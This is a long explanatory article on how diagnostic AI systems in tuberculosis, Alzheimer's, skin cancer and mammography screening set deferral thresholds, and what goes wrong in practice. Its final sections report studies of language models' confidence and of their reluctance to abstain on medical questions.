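A negative sputum test doesn't always mean that a high score was wrong. In Uganda, 23.7% of people who scored 0.9 or more tested positive. If the test detects 84.5% of cases, about 28% of these high scorers had tuberculosis, as did about 5.7% of those who tested negative. That 5.7% is higher than the risk of about 4.4% among people who score between 0.5 and 0.89, before any sputum test. A programme that tests people in this lower range should logically offer another sample or a culture to high scorers who test negative. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people who live with tuberculosis patients, in which more than 30% of those with a high score and a negative first test were later found to have the disease.

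### Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease

Memory clinics can now test blood for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that rises as amyloid builds up in the brain. A single cut-off misclassifies a fair number of people. *Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181* reports that, among 199 people in two Portuguese cities, the cut-off missed 5 of the 107 who had amyloid and wrongly flagged 19 of the 92 who didn't.

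*Cut‐points and gray zones* describes a rule with two cut-offs. In some versions, the cut-offs apply to the p-tau217 level, adjusted for age and sex. In others, they apply to a risk score that combines the level with age and the *APOE* gene. The clinic sets the lower cut-off to keep a chosen sensitivity (90%, 95% or 97.5%) and the upper one to keep a chosen specificity. Patients who fall between the two have a PET brain scan or a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back.

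A simple model shows how the middle group grows as the clinic demands more accuracy. Suppose that test results follow two bell curves of equal width, one for people with amyloid and one for people without, with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. This distance fits the Portuguese results. If the clinic requires a sensitivity and a specificity of q, the share of patients in the middle is

q − Φ(2.5 − z)

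where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the point with a share q below it. This share is the same for people with and without amyloid, so it doesn't depend on the prevalence. For 1,000 patients, and a second test that is always right:

| Sensitivity and specificity required | Patients sent for a second test | Patients misclassified | Extra tests per further error avoided |
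|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 100 | |
| 95% | 146 | 50 | 2.7 |
| 97.5% | 270 | 25 | 4.9 |
| 99% | 421 | 10 | 10 |

The number of further tests needed to avoid one more error roughly doubles at each step. Real results don't follow bell curves exactly, but published figures are of a similar size. *The clinical translation of blood biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease* reports that the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid can reach 95% accuracy with no more than 20% of patients getting intermediate results. The amyloid blood test described earlier left 27.1% with intermediate results for a less demanding target, so using a better blood test can avoid as many scans as accepting a looser target.

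Patients above the upper cut-off skip the second test, so the cases it misses matter less than in tuberculosis screening. In the model at 95%, 80.4% of people with amyloid are above the upper cut-off and 14.6% are in the middle. If the second test finds 90% of those in the middle, overall sensitivity is 80.4% + 13.1%, or 93.5%. If everyone above the lower cut-off needed a positive second test, overall sensitivity would be 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

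Requiring both tests can still make sense when amyloid is less common. *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease* studies people without cognitive impairment, sets the blood cut-off at 95% specificity, and checks every positive blood test with a scan or spinal fluid. If 20% of such people have amyloid and the blood test works as well as in the model, testing 1,000 people would give 161 true positives and 40 false positives, so one positive result in five would be wrong. In a memory clinic where 54% of patients have amyloid, as in the Portuguese data, only one positive result in 20 would be wrong at the same cut-off.

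### Skin lesions

In England, family doctors send people with suspicious skin lesions to an urgent cancer pathway. Only 6% of these urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments. The assessment allows hospitals to use DERM, a program made by Skin Analytics, for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

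DERM analyses a magnified photograph and gives a suspected diagnosis instead of a score. If a lesion has features of several types, DERM picks the most serious, which works like a low threshold. Patients with a benign label leave the urgent pathway with advice on when to seek help. A dermatologist reviews the other cases remotely and decides on the next step, which may be a biopsy. Hospitals can also have a person check the benign labels. NICE requires this check for people with black or brown skin because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin.

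Some cases are deferred before DERM analyzes a photograph. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, a study in North West England, lists lesions that the program can't assess, including ulcerated lesions, those wider than 2.3 cm, and those on the palms, soles or genitals. Patients with four or more lesions are also ineligible. A referral rate that counts only eligible lesions therefore overstates how much work the program saves.

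The largest published results come from two hospitals that used DERM between July 2021 and October 2022. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) report a melanoma sensitivity of 95% to 100%, depending on the program's version, based on 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes. At 95%, the program missed 1 melanoma in 20. Skin Analytics staff co-wrote the study, and Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note in a commentary on it that the company changed the program partway through.

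The North West England study is more recent but covers only 1,230 lesions. At a cancer rate of 6%, that is about 74 cancers. Even if DERM had missed none of them, the true miss rate could be as high as 4%, and the uncertainty for melanoma alone would be larger.

DERM's effect on referrals is also unsettled. UKAuthority's *AI powered skin cancer detection tool approved for conditional NHS use* mentions early findings that it could halve urgent referrals, but NICE considers it unclear whether the tool would free up dermatologists' time.

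Suppose DERM labels half of 10,000 urgent referrals benign and detects 95% of all skin cancers. Dermatologists review the other 5,000 cases, which contain 570 cancers, or one for about every 9 reviews. The benign group contains the remaining 30 cancers, or one for every 167 people. According to NICE, the company charges £17 for one of its dermatologists to check a case, on top of £30 for the AI assessment. Checking the whole benign group would cost £85,000, or about £2,800 per cancer if the dermatologists caught all 30. At a sensitivity of 99%, the benign group would contain only 6 cancers, and catching them all would cost about £14,000 per cancer.

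Some of the 30 would be slow-growing cancers for which a delay matters little, and some patients would come back when the lesion changed. But £2,800 seems a small price for avoiding a late melanoma diagnosis. The case for keeping the human check is strong until the evidence is good enough to distinguish 95% from 99%.

### How the second tests compare

A sputum test does almost no harm and mainly takes up laboratory time, so it can be worth doing even when dozens of tests find one case. Testing may also come to need less laboratory time. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* announces recommendations for testing several people's sputum together and for using tongue swabs, which could also help people who can't cough up a sample.

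A lumbar puncture is unpleasant and can cause headaches, and a PET scan is expensive and exposes the patient to radiation. But these tests find amyloid in about half of the patients in the middle group. A dermatologist's review of a photograph does no physical harm but takes a specialist's time. A biopsy leaves a wound and often a scar, which is a reason to have the dermatologist look first.

The errors of the second test are easiest to see in tuberculosis, because researchers can compare the sputum test with a culture. Studies that evaluate an AI usually treat PET scans and biopsies as correct, which hides those tests' errors. The study of preclinical Alzheimer's disease partly avoids this problem by using spinal fluid to check results confirmed by a PET scan, and PET scans to check results confirmed by spinal fluid.

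The sputum test and the PET scan can also correct many of the first test's false alarms, because they measure something different. The sputum test detects bacterial DNA instead of shadows on an X-ray, and the PET scan detects amyloid in the brain instead of tau in the blood. The dermatologist who reviews a DERM case, however, sees the same photograph as the program. In the experiment described earlier, dermatologists did little better than chance on skin images that five networks had all got wrong. If a check of the benign group caught only half of the missed cancers, the cost per cancer caught would double to about £5,700. A biopsy does provide new information, but only for patients whose lesions the program or a dermatologist has already found suspicious.

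## Why can a deferral rule miss more patients in use than it did in testing?

Many deferral results so far come from past data and depend on assumptions, any of which can fail in use. Researchers took the readings that doctors had made without AI and assumed that the doctors would decide the same way on patients a model deferred to them. They also had to assume that every deferred patient would get the next test, and that patients and equipment would stay the same after the study.

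### What clinicians do when a model defers

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the assumption about doctors. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection. The participants were 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each has its own treatment.

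Each clinician worked through nine written cases, drawn from 45 based on real patients, and decided which treatments to give. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, a model scored each cause from 0 to 100. One group of clinicians saw every score. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the deferral rule was far better than a real one could be: about nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. These are the results for the conditions the model mostly got wrong:

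| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Condition present but untreated (false negative) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Condition absent but treated (false positive) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong AI scores prevented nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. When a condition was present, clinicians left it untreated about as often after a deferral as after a score that wrongly indicated it was unlikely. A simulation based on their decisions without AI would have predicted a false negative rate of 31%.

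Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. Another possibility is that the scores on display made those conditions come to mind more easily than the deferred one. The first explanation seems incomplete. If clinicians had simply read "defers" as "no", they should also have given less unnecessary treatment than they did without AI, and they didn't. (The estimates are imprecise enough to hide a modest fall.)

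The false negative rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Experience or training might therefore limit this increase, but the comparison was exploratory, with no significance tests, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. Profession probably doesn't explain the difference, since false negatives rose by about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

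The clinicians were also answering an online survey that took most of them about 20 minutes. On a ward, they might feel more pressure to get the diagnosis right, and they could order another test or see how the patient responded to treatment. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in false negatives.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that people were more accurate when told that a model had deferred. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the researchers varied whether participants knew this and whether they saw the model's prediction. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with neither piece of information and 61.9% when they knew only that the model had deferred.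 Seeing the prediction made them less accurate overall, because it raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants concentrated harder because they took a deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult. The clinicians also rated cases as harder when the model deferred, but they missed more. One difference is that participants answered a single question about each photograph, while the clinicians had three to answer and saw scores for some of them. Accuracy also might not reveal a change in the type of error. Bondi and colleagues doubt their result would hold for other data or for experts.

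Both experiments support hiding the model's prediction when it defers, but neither supports assuming that people then behave as if there were no model. In the invented example of 10,000 patients, a reader who misses 10% of the 39 cases in the middle band misses about 4. If knowing about the deferral raised that rate by 11 percentage points, as in the clinicians' experiment, the reader would miss about 8. A hospital could avoid this by automatically testing every deferred patient. If the next step is for a person to read the images, the hospital could mix the deferred ones with others so that the reader doesn't know which were deferred.

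A reader who checks patients the AI has called negative may also be less careful. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance "AI Omission Trust", and argues that it becomes more dangerous as clinicians come to trust the system. In the German screening study, readers may have been less careful with mammograms tagged normal, though the evidence for this was weak.

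### Advice that leads to more testing

Clinicians can also order more tests than a simulation predicts. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 US clinicians who see patients remotely to assess sore throats from a photograph and a list of symptoms. The clinicians had the Centor score, a familiar checklist that estimates the chance of a strep infection, for the first four patients and a mock AI for the next four. The AI gave a positive or negative answer with one of three kinds of supporting information.

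The AI was right every time, though the clinicians didn't know this. With its help they identified about 60% of the infections, compared with 10% using the checklist. But they also requested laboratory tests for more of the patients without an infection. They tested 30% of these patients when using the checklist, 45% when the AI showed accuracy figures, and 51% when it showed the features behind its answer. When it showed example images, they tested 40%, which was not significantly different from the checklist. Clinicians reported less trust in the two versions that led to more testing, so they may have wanted a test to confirm an answer they didn't believe.

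If the clinicians had accepted every negative answer, none of these patients would have had a test. The size of the increase is uncertain, because each clinician saw only two uninfected patients with each tool, and saw different patients with the AI than with the checklist. But no study has shown the opposite effect in this setting. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI for remote consultations, and none reported a reduction in unnecessary referrals.

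### Deferred patients who never get the test

In the invented example, the hospital clears 4 ill patients and sends the 39 ill patients in the middle band for a perfect test. If a fifth of deferred patients never get the test, and they are as likely to be ill as the other deferred patients, about 8 of the 39 go undiagnosed. Missed cases then rise from 4 to about 12, although the classifier and its thresholds work exactly as they did in testing.

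Losing only a fifth would be good by the standards of some eye-screening programmes. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,121 eye examinations of people with diabetes in Pennsylvania. Human graders had reviewed the photographs and recommended a visit to an eye specialist or optometrist. Only 32.3% of the examinations led to a recorded visit within six months. The figure was 28.2% when the photographs were missing or too poor to grade, which is the closest equivalent to a deferral. Some patients may have gone to outside clinics that sent no records, so the true rates could be higher. If only 32.3% of the deferred patients in the invented example had their test, the hospital would miss about 30 cases, compared with 43 if it tested nobody in the middle band.

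Patients seem more likely to attend follow-up if they get their result quickly. In Pennsylvania, patients whom staff contacted within 30 days were more likely to attend than those contacted much later or not at all. An AI can give a result while the patient is still in the clinic. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which nearly half of patients didn't attend follow-up even after an AI assessment, though more attended than after human grading (51.5% against 39.6%).

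A prompt result doesn't help patients who can't get to the next appointment. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that only 9 of the 64 patients referred after AI screening saw an ophthalmologist. Staff reached 28 of the 64, and the most common reason for not going was the harvest.

The tuberculosis programme in Manila lost far fewer patients because staff collected sputum at the screening site. Carnimeo and colleagues report that 97.9% of the people the software referred had their sample tested. A programme that can't do the second test on the same day should measure attendance before it relies on a deferral band. Most of the economic models in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* either assume that attendance is the same with AI as without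 it or leave attendance out.

Poor attendance also changes the best thresholds. Suppose that a share a of deferred patients attend, that the test is perfect, and that those who don't attend cost nothing to test and receive no treatment. With the earlier symbols (T for the cost of a test, F for a missed case and A for a false alarm), deferring a patient has an expected cost of

aT + (1 − a)pF

Setting this equal to pF, the cost of clearing the patient, gives a lower threshold of T/F, the same as before. Setting it equal to (1 − p)A, the cost of treating at once, gives

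Upper threshold = [A − aT] / [A + (1 − a)F]

With the example costs of 1, 100 and 10, the upper threshold falls from 90% when everyone attends to about 31% when four in five do. Treatment at the first visit is most worthwhile for patients who are probably ill, because they lose the most if they don't return. Poor attendance doesn't justify clearing more low-risk patients.

### Changes in patients, scanners and software

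In the invented example, 1% of patients are ill, and the low band contains 4% of them and about 81% of the healthy patients. If the hospital starts using the classifier on a group in which 5% are ill, and the scores of ill and healthy patients are distributed as before, the low band will contain 20 of the 500 ill patients in every 10,000, along with about 7,670 healthy ones. The false omission rate will rise from 0.05% to about 0.26%, and the hospital will miss 20 patients in every 10,000 instead of 4.

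The scores are no longer calibrated, but a hospital that monitored only sensitivity would miss this because sensitivity hasn't changed. A score that meant a 0.19% risk in the old group now means a risk of about 1%. To keep clearing only patients whose risk is below 1%, the hospital would have to lower the threshold on the old scale to 0.19%.

The distribution of scores also usually changes between testing and use. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* cites a pooled analysis of five South African screening studies in which the X-ray software CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.85 for people with symptoms and 0.79 for people without. A threshold that finds 90% of cases among people who come to a clinic with a cough may therefore find a smaller share among people who feel well.

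A different scanner can have a larger effect. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines, and differences in age, breast density and other recorded risk factors didn't explain the gap. With one threshold for all three, the AI behaved like this:

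| Machine | Mammograms flagged | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 90.5% | 76.9% |
| GE | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 90.5% | 77.6% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 65.7% | 95.4% |

The same threshold was, in effect, much stricter on the Philips machines. A clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one would see its caseload fall sharply and might welcome the drop. Lowering the threshold from 23 to 16 for the Philips machines raised their sensitivity to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for AI use, but the Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers, and they chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure performance.

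Scores can also drift in the other direction, which raises the number of patients recalled. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set thresholds for Google's mammography AI on British data from around 2016, then ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023. At the two services that ran the sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers wanted to recall 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers made the thresholds stricter. In their older data, the recall rate had already been 10.9% with a newer model of scanner, compared with 6.3% with the same manufacturer's previous model.

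The new thresholds were based mainly on the recall rate, which is available within days. But bringing the recall rate back down doesn't show how many cancers the rule now misses. The weekly figures also varied a lot, which makes it hard to tell a real change from chance.

Software updates raise the same problem, as the Vietnamese comparison of tuberculosis software showed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that commercial mammography models are updated regularly. If an update lowered the scores, a programme would do fewer tests and miss more cases, and staff would be less likely to complain than if the update had increased their workload.

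### When one threshold is worse for some groups

Deferral can make a system more accurate overall and less accurate for a particular group. This happens when the group's errors are mostly confident ones, because a rule that withholds doubtful answers then removes the wrong cases. Suppose that a hospital defers the least confident 20% of patients in each of two groups:

| Group | Errors before deferral | Accuracy | Errors among those kept | Accuracy |
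|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90 of 900 | 90.0% | 30 of 720 | 95.8% |
| Smaller group | 20 of 100 | 80.0% | 18 of 80 | 77.5% |
| Everyone | 110 of 1,000 | 89.0% | 48 of 800 | 94.0% |

Deferral removes two-thirds of the errors in the larger group but only a tenth of those in the smaller one. The smaller group might be patients whose form of the disease was rare in the training data, and to whom the classifier gives low scores with high confidence. Overall accuracy would rise from 89% to 94%, and the hospital might conclude that the rule had made everyone safer.

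Changing a threshold can have a similar effect without any deferral. When Blum and colleagues replaced the single threshold with one for each machine, the number of cancers flagged rose from 109 to 111 out of 130, and the number of mammograms flagged fell by about 1,300. But the threshold for the Siemens machines went up, and the AI flagged 65 of the 74 cancers in women screened on them, down from 67. The change was probably still an improvement, because it gave women screened on the Philips machines a fairer chance of a diagnosis.

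Studies of demographic groups often have too few ill patients to find differences of this kind. Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density in 115,973 women, and found no systematic disparities. In two groups, however, the AI failed to show that its sensitivity was at most 5 percentage points below the reader's. Among women from the most deprived areas, its sensitivity was 7 points higher, but with an uncertainty of about 17 points either way. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower. At the study's average cancer rate, that group would contain about 20 cancers, so the gap amounts to about one woman.

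These results are evidence against large disparities, but they provide little evidence about moderate ones in small groups. Neither study deferred patients based on the AI's confidence, so they don't show whether deferral would widen a gap between groups. A hospital could check by comparing how many ill patients the rule clears in each group before and after the hospital introduces the deferral band.

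### Finding the cases a rule has missed

These problems are all hard to notice because cleared patients have no further test. In the invented example, the hospital's records show 39 cases in the middle band and 57 in the high band. The 4 cases in the low band go unrecorded until the patients fall ill or have another test. If the low band had 40 missed cases instead of 4, the records would look the same for months or years.

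A hospital can spot some warning signs without finding the missed cases. It can track the share of patients in each band, separately for each scanner and software version. This would have revealed the low Philips scores within weeks, without requiring any diagnoses. It can also track how many deferred patients turn out to be ill. In the prevalence example, that share rises from 2.0% to 9.7%, which strongly suggests that the low band has become riskier too. Neither check finds ill patients whom the software labels healthy with high confidence, like many of those missed by the Bulgarian stroke software.

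A hospital can estimate how many ill patients the rule misses by testing a random sample of those it clears. In the Ugandan tuberculosis study, such an audit could have measured the rate of positive results among people with scores below 0.1, which was assumed to be 0.1% to 0.3%. Testing a random 3,000 of them would have produced about 3 positive results at the lower rate and 9 at the higher. That is enough for a rough estimate, but it would have added about 40% to the roughly 7,200 sputum tests the programme did in all.

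Audits make better use of tests if they sample more heavily just below the threshold, where more of the missed cases are likely to be. Suppose the hospital tests one in five patients just below the threshold and one in fifty of those with the lowest scores. When it estimates the total number of missed cases, each case found in the first group counts as 5 and each case in the second as 50. It still needs to test some patients with the lowest scores to find the AI's confident errors. Random audits suit cheap and harmless tests such as sputum samples. A lumbar puncture would be hard to justify for someone at very low risk, so for such tests the hospital has to rely on later diagnoses to find missed cases.

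Registry linkage finds later diagnoses by matching screening records to a national or regional list of patients with the disease. *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening* used three years of tuberculosis notifications from a Chinese county that had X-rayed people aged 65 and over. The software had flagged 84 of the 101 confirmed cases and radiologists had flagged 46, but the software had also flagged about ten times as many X-rays overall. The registry revealed 17 cases that the software would have cleared, though it can't include people whose tuberculosis was never diagnosed.

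The apparent miss rate depends heavily on the length of follow-up. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found by screening, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers diagnosed between rounds or at the next screen, over 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity over the same period was 43.7%.

Registries are also slow. Women in Britain have a mammogram every three years, so the software may be updated before all the missed cancers have been counted. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish study, followed women until their next screen or for up to 24 months.

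A silent trial can catch some problems before they affect anyone. The software scores every new patient, but staff don't see the scores. The London study was one such trial, so the AI's excessive recall rate caused no unnecessary recalls. Every woman still had the usual readings, so the study could also show which screen-detected cancers the AI would have missed. But its 9,266 women had only 73 such cancers, too few to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity. And because nobody acts on the scores, a silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to a deferral or whether patients attend the next test.

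### What regulators require when a threshold changes

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A new threshold or a retrained model can be such a change. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test each one. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

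The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation generally requires a manufacturer to get approval from its notified body, the organisation that certified the device, for changes that could affect safety or performance. If a high-risk AI system keeps learning in use, the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the provider specify changes in advance so that they don't require a new assessment.

These rules mostly apply to changes the manufacturer makes. A hospital that buys a new scanner or starts screening a higher-risk group hasn't changed the product, so the threshold may get no outside review even if it now misses several times as many patients. There may also be no outside review when a tuberculosis programme chooses its own threshold within the range the manufacturer allows. Before such a change, the hospital can run the old and new arrangements on the same patients and have someone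 examine every patient whom only the new one would clear.

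## Can language models tell when a diagnosis needs another test?

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, answers in words, so a hospital that wants to set a threshold for the model's confidence must first measure that confidence as a number. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) had a model read medical reports and state the probability p of a disorder. Their system defers a report to a person when 2|p − 0.5| is below a threshold. A stated probability of 60% scores 0.2, and one of 95% scores 0.9. This is the minimum-confidence rule on a different scale, so it has the same problem with rare diseases. The system also shows the person the model's guess and reasons, although the experiments with clinicians described earlier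 supported hiding them.

Another method uses token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the reply has to be a single letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D can serve as confidence scores. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to set a threshold on these scores. In one version, 30% of the questions are used to find a threshold that the correct option's probability meets 90% of the time. Every option that meets this threshold on a new question is then kept. For example, if the threshold is 0.15 and the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, two options remain, and a hospital could treat that as a reason to defer. This method can't be used with OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI doesn't reveal their token probabilities.

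The third way is to ask the model the same question several times and apply a voting rule, such as accepting a diagnosis only if at least 8 of 10 answers agree. Repeated runs of one model tend to share their mistakes, so the answers can agree and still be wrong.

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) found that the reliability of measures of a model's confidence varies by medical specialty and question type, so a threshold that works in one specialty may not work in another.

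### Two thresholds on GPT-5's percentages

Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, applied an ordinary deferral band to the percentages that language models stated. They showed four OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Nano) images from inside the bladder and asked for the probability of each of four tissue types, two of them cancerous. The main analysis used 1,433 white-light images.

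They set penalties of 2 for a missed tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for a deferral, then used 287 of the images to find the pair of thresholds with the lowest total penalty. For GPT-5 with the most detailed prompt, the thresholds were 5% and 85%. The formulas for a perfect second test give 7.5% (0.15/2) and 85% (1 − 0.15). The close match may be partly luck, since GPT-5's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average.

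GPT-5 classified 62.0% of the images and deferred the rest. On the 889 images it classified, its accuracy was 98.1%, its sensitivity 99.1% and its specificity 94.6%, which works out to about 17 errors (6 missed tumours and 11 false alarms). With no deferral, its sensitivity was only 82.5%.

The coverage makes the rule look more useful for clearing patients than it was. Most of the images GPT-5 kept were ones it called malignant. It called only about 200 benign, or 14% of the total, and the 6 missed tumours were among those, a false omission rate of about 3%. The images also came from only 23 patients, and the reported results include the images used to set the thresholds. (The paper's discussion credits the best result to GPT-5-Mini, but its results section gives it to GPT-5.)

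For GPT-5-Nano, the rule with the lowest overall penalty was to defer every image to a human. Prat and colleagues call this a degenerate solution, but it is useful because it shows that the model's answers weren't worth using at the penalty set for a human reading. That penalty is debatable, since it makes a missed tumour only about 13 times as bad as a reading, whereas the running example made a missed case 100 times as bad as a test.

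### Exam questions with no right answer

Several benchmarks test whether a model will decline to answer when it should. In MedAbstain, Machcha and colleagues removed key details from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged abstaining appropriate for 77.6% of a sample of the altered questions. The model abstained on only 13.2% of those.

When the model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time. A model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time, so there is no sign that it picked the right questions, though Machcha and colleagues take the result as a sign that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions with 7 abstentions, which is too few to conclude much more. Across the full benchmark, offering the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty more than removing the key details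 did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQAbstain, which removes the correct answer from the options and adds "I abstain". Models rarely chose that option, even when the question was hidden.

High accuracy doesn't stop a model from answering when it should abstain. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models did well on questions that included the correct option, but when it was removed they still picked an answer 53% to 82% of the time, even though they could abstain. A prompt that encouraged caution cut the average rate of these answers from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the unaltered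 questions right.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, still answered 54% of the unanswerable questions in a medical question set that includes images. This was the lowest rate of any model tested.

These rates are not miss rates, because real patients don't come with a list of options that omits the right one, and a model trained on exams may assume that it has to choose. Handler and colleagues therefore also used open-ended questions. The models answered prematurely in 73% to 96% of cases when a question lacked important details but contained no obvious danger signs, and in 5% to 36% when the case was plainly urgent. This is worrying for deferral because the patients a hospital might wrongly clear are mostly those who don't look urgent.

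### Decide, ask or defer

When a model abstains from a diagnosis, the case may require one more fact about the patient, or it may require a doctor to take over. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, treated these as separate choices. For each of 50 synthetic patients, they created four cases, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the recorded symptoms and history, for a total of 200 cases. Without being told how much information was still hidden, three models chose whether to give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician.

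| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models disagreed in 137 of the 200 cases. GPT sent 17 times as many cases to a clinician as Gemini did. Counting "ask" and "defer" together as abstaining would make the two models look more alike, with GPT abstaining 46.5% of the time and Gemini 35%. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all it needed.

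Yang and Wu also gave Qwen a plain choice between deciding and abstaining, with the same evidence:

| Qwen's final result | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 52.5% | 39.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| No diagnosis | 31.5% | 46.0% |

The extra option prevented many correct diagnoses but hardly any wrong ones. Accuracy among the cases Qwen decided fell from 77% to 72%. Its questions didn't clearly help either. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after an answer to a question it had chosen, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen fact, but the diagnoses were right about equally often (65% and 67%).

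For anyone setting a threshold, the most important result is that Qwen's first choice depended heavily on the options available. It chose to diagnose at once in 68.5% of situations when the alternative was to abstain, but in only 18.5% when it could also ask a question. The evidence was the same in both cases, so Qwen evidently has no stable level of confidence above which it diagnoses. The results don't show which choices were right, because the dataset has no correct answers for when to ask or defer. The questions were about symptoms or history, and asking them is much cheaper than ordering a scan.

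### Learning when to commit

DoC is a small model that either gives a diagnosis or defers after every two utterances in a medical conversation. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (*DoC*, 2026) trained it in two stages. They first estimated when each training conversation contained enough evidence, which they defined as the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which a helper model consistently got the diagnosis right at least 6 times out of 8. They trained DoC to defer before that point and diagnose after it. In the second stage, they rewarded it for a correct first diagnosis, for giving it early, and for staying correct afterwards.

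They compared DoC with classifiers that commit whenever their top probability exceeds 0.5. These are the results for the better of the two classifiers, on 60 ambulance-crew simulations and 69 medical interviews:

| Conversations and rule | First diagnosis correct | Earliness | Wrong or withdrawn afterwards | Reversal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, fixed threshold | 53.9% | 70.1% | 24.7% | 42.1 |
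| Ambulance, DoC | 76.7% | 66.1% | 16.4% | 20.5 |
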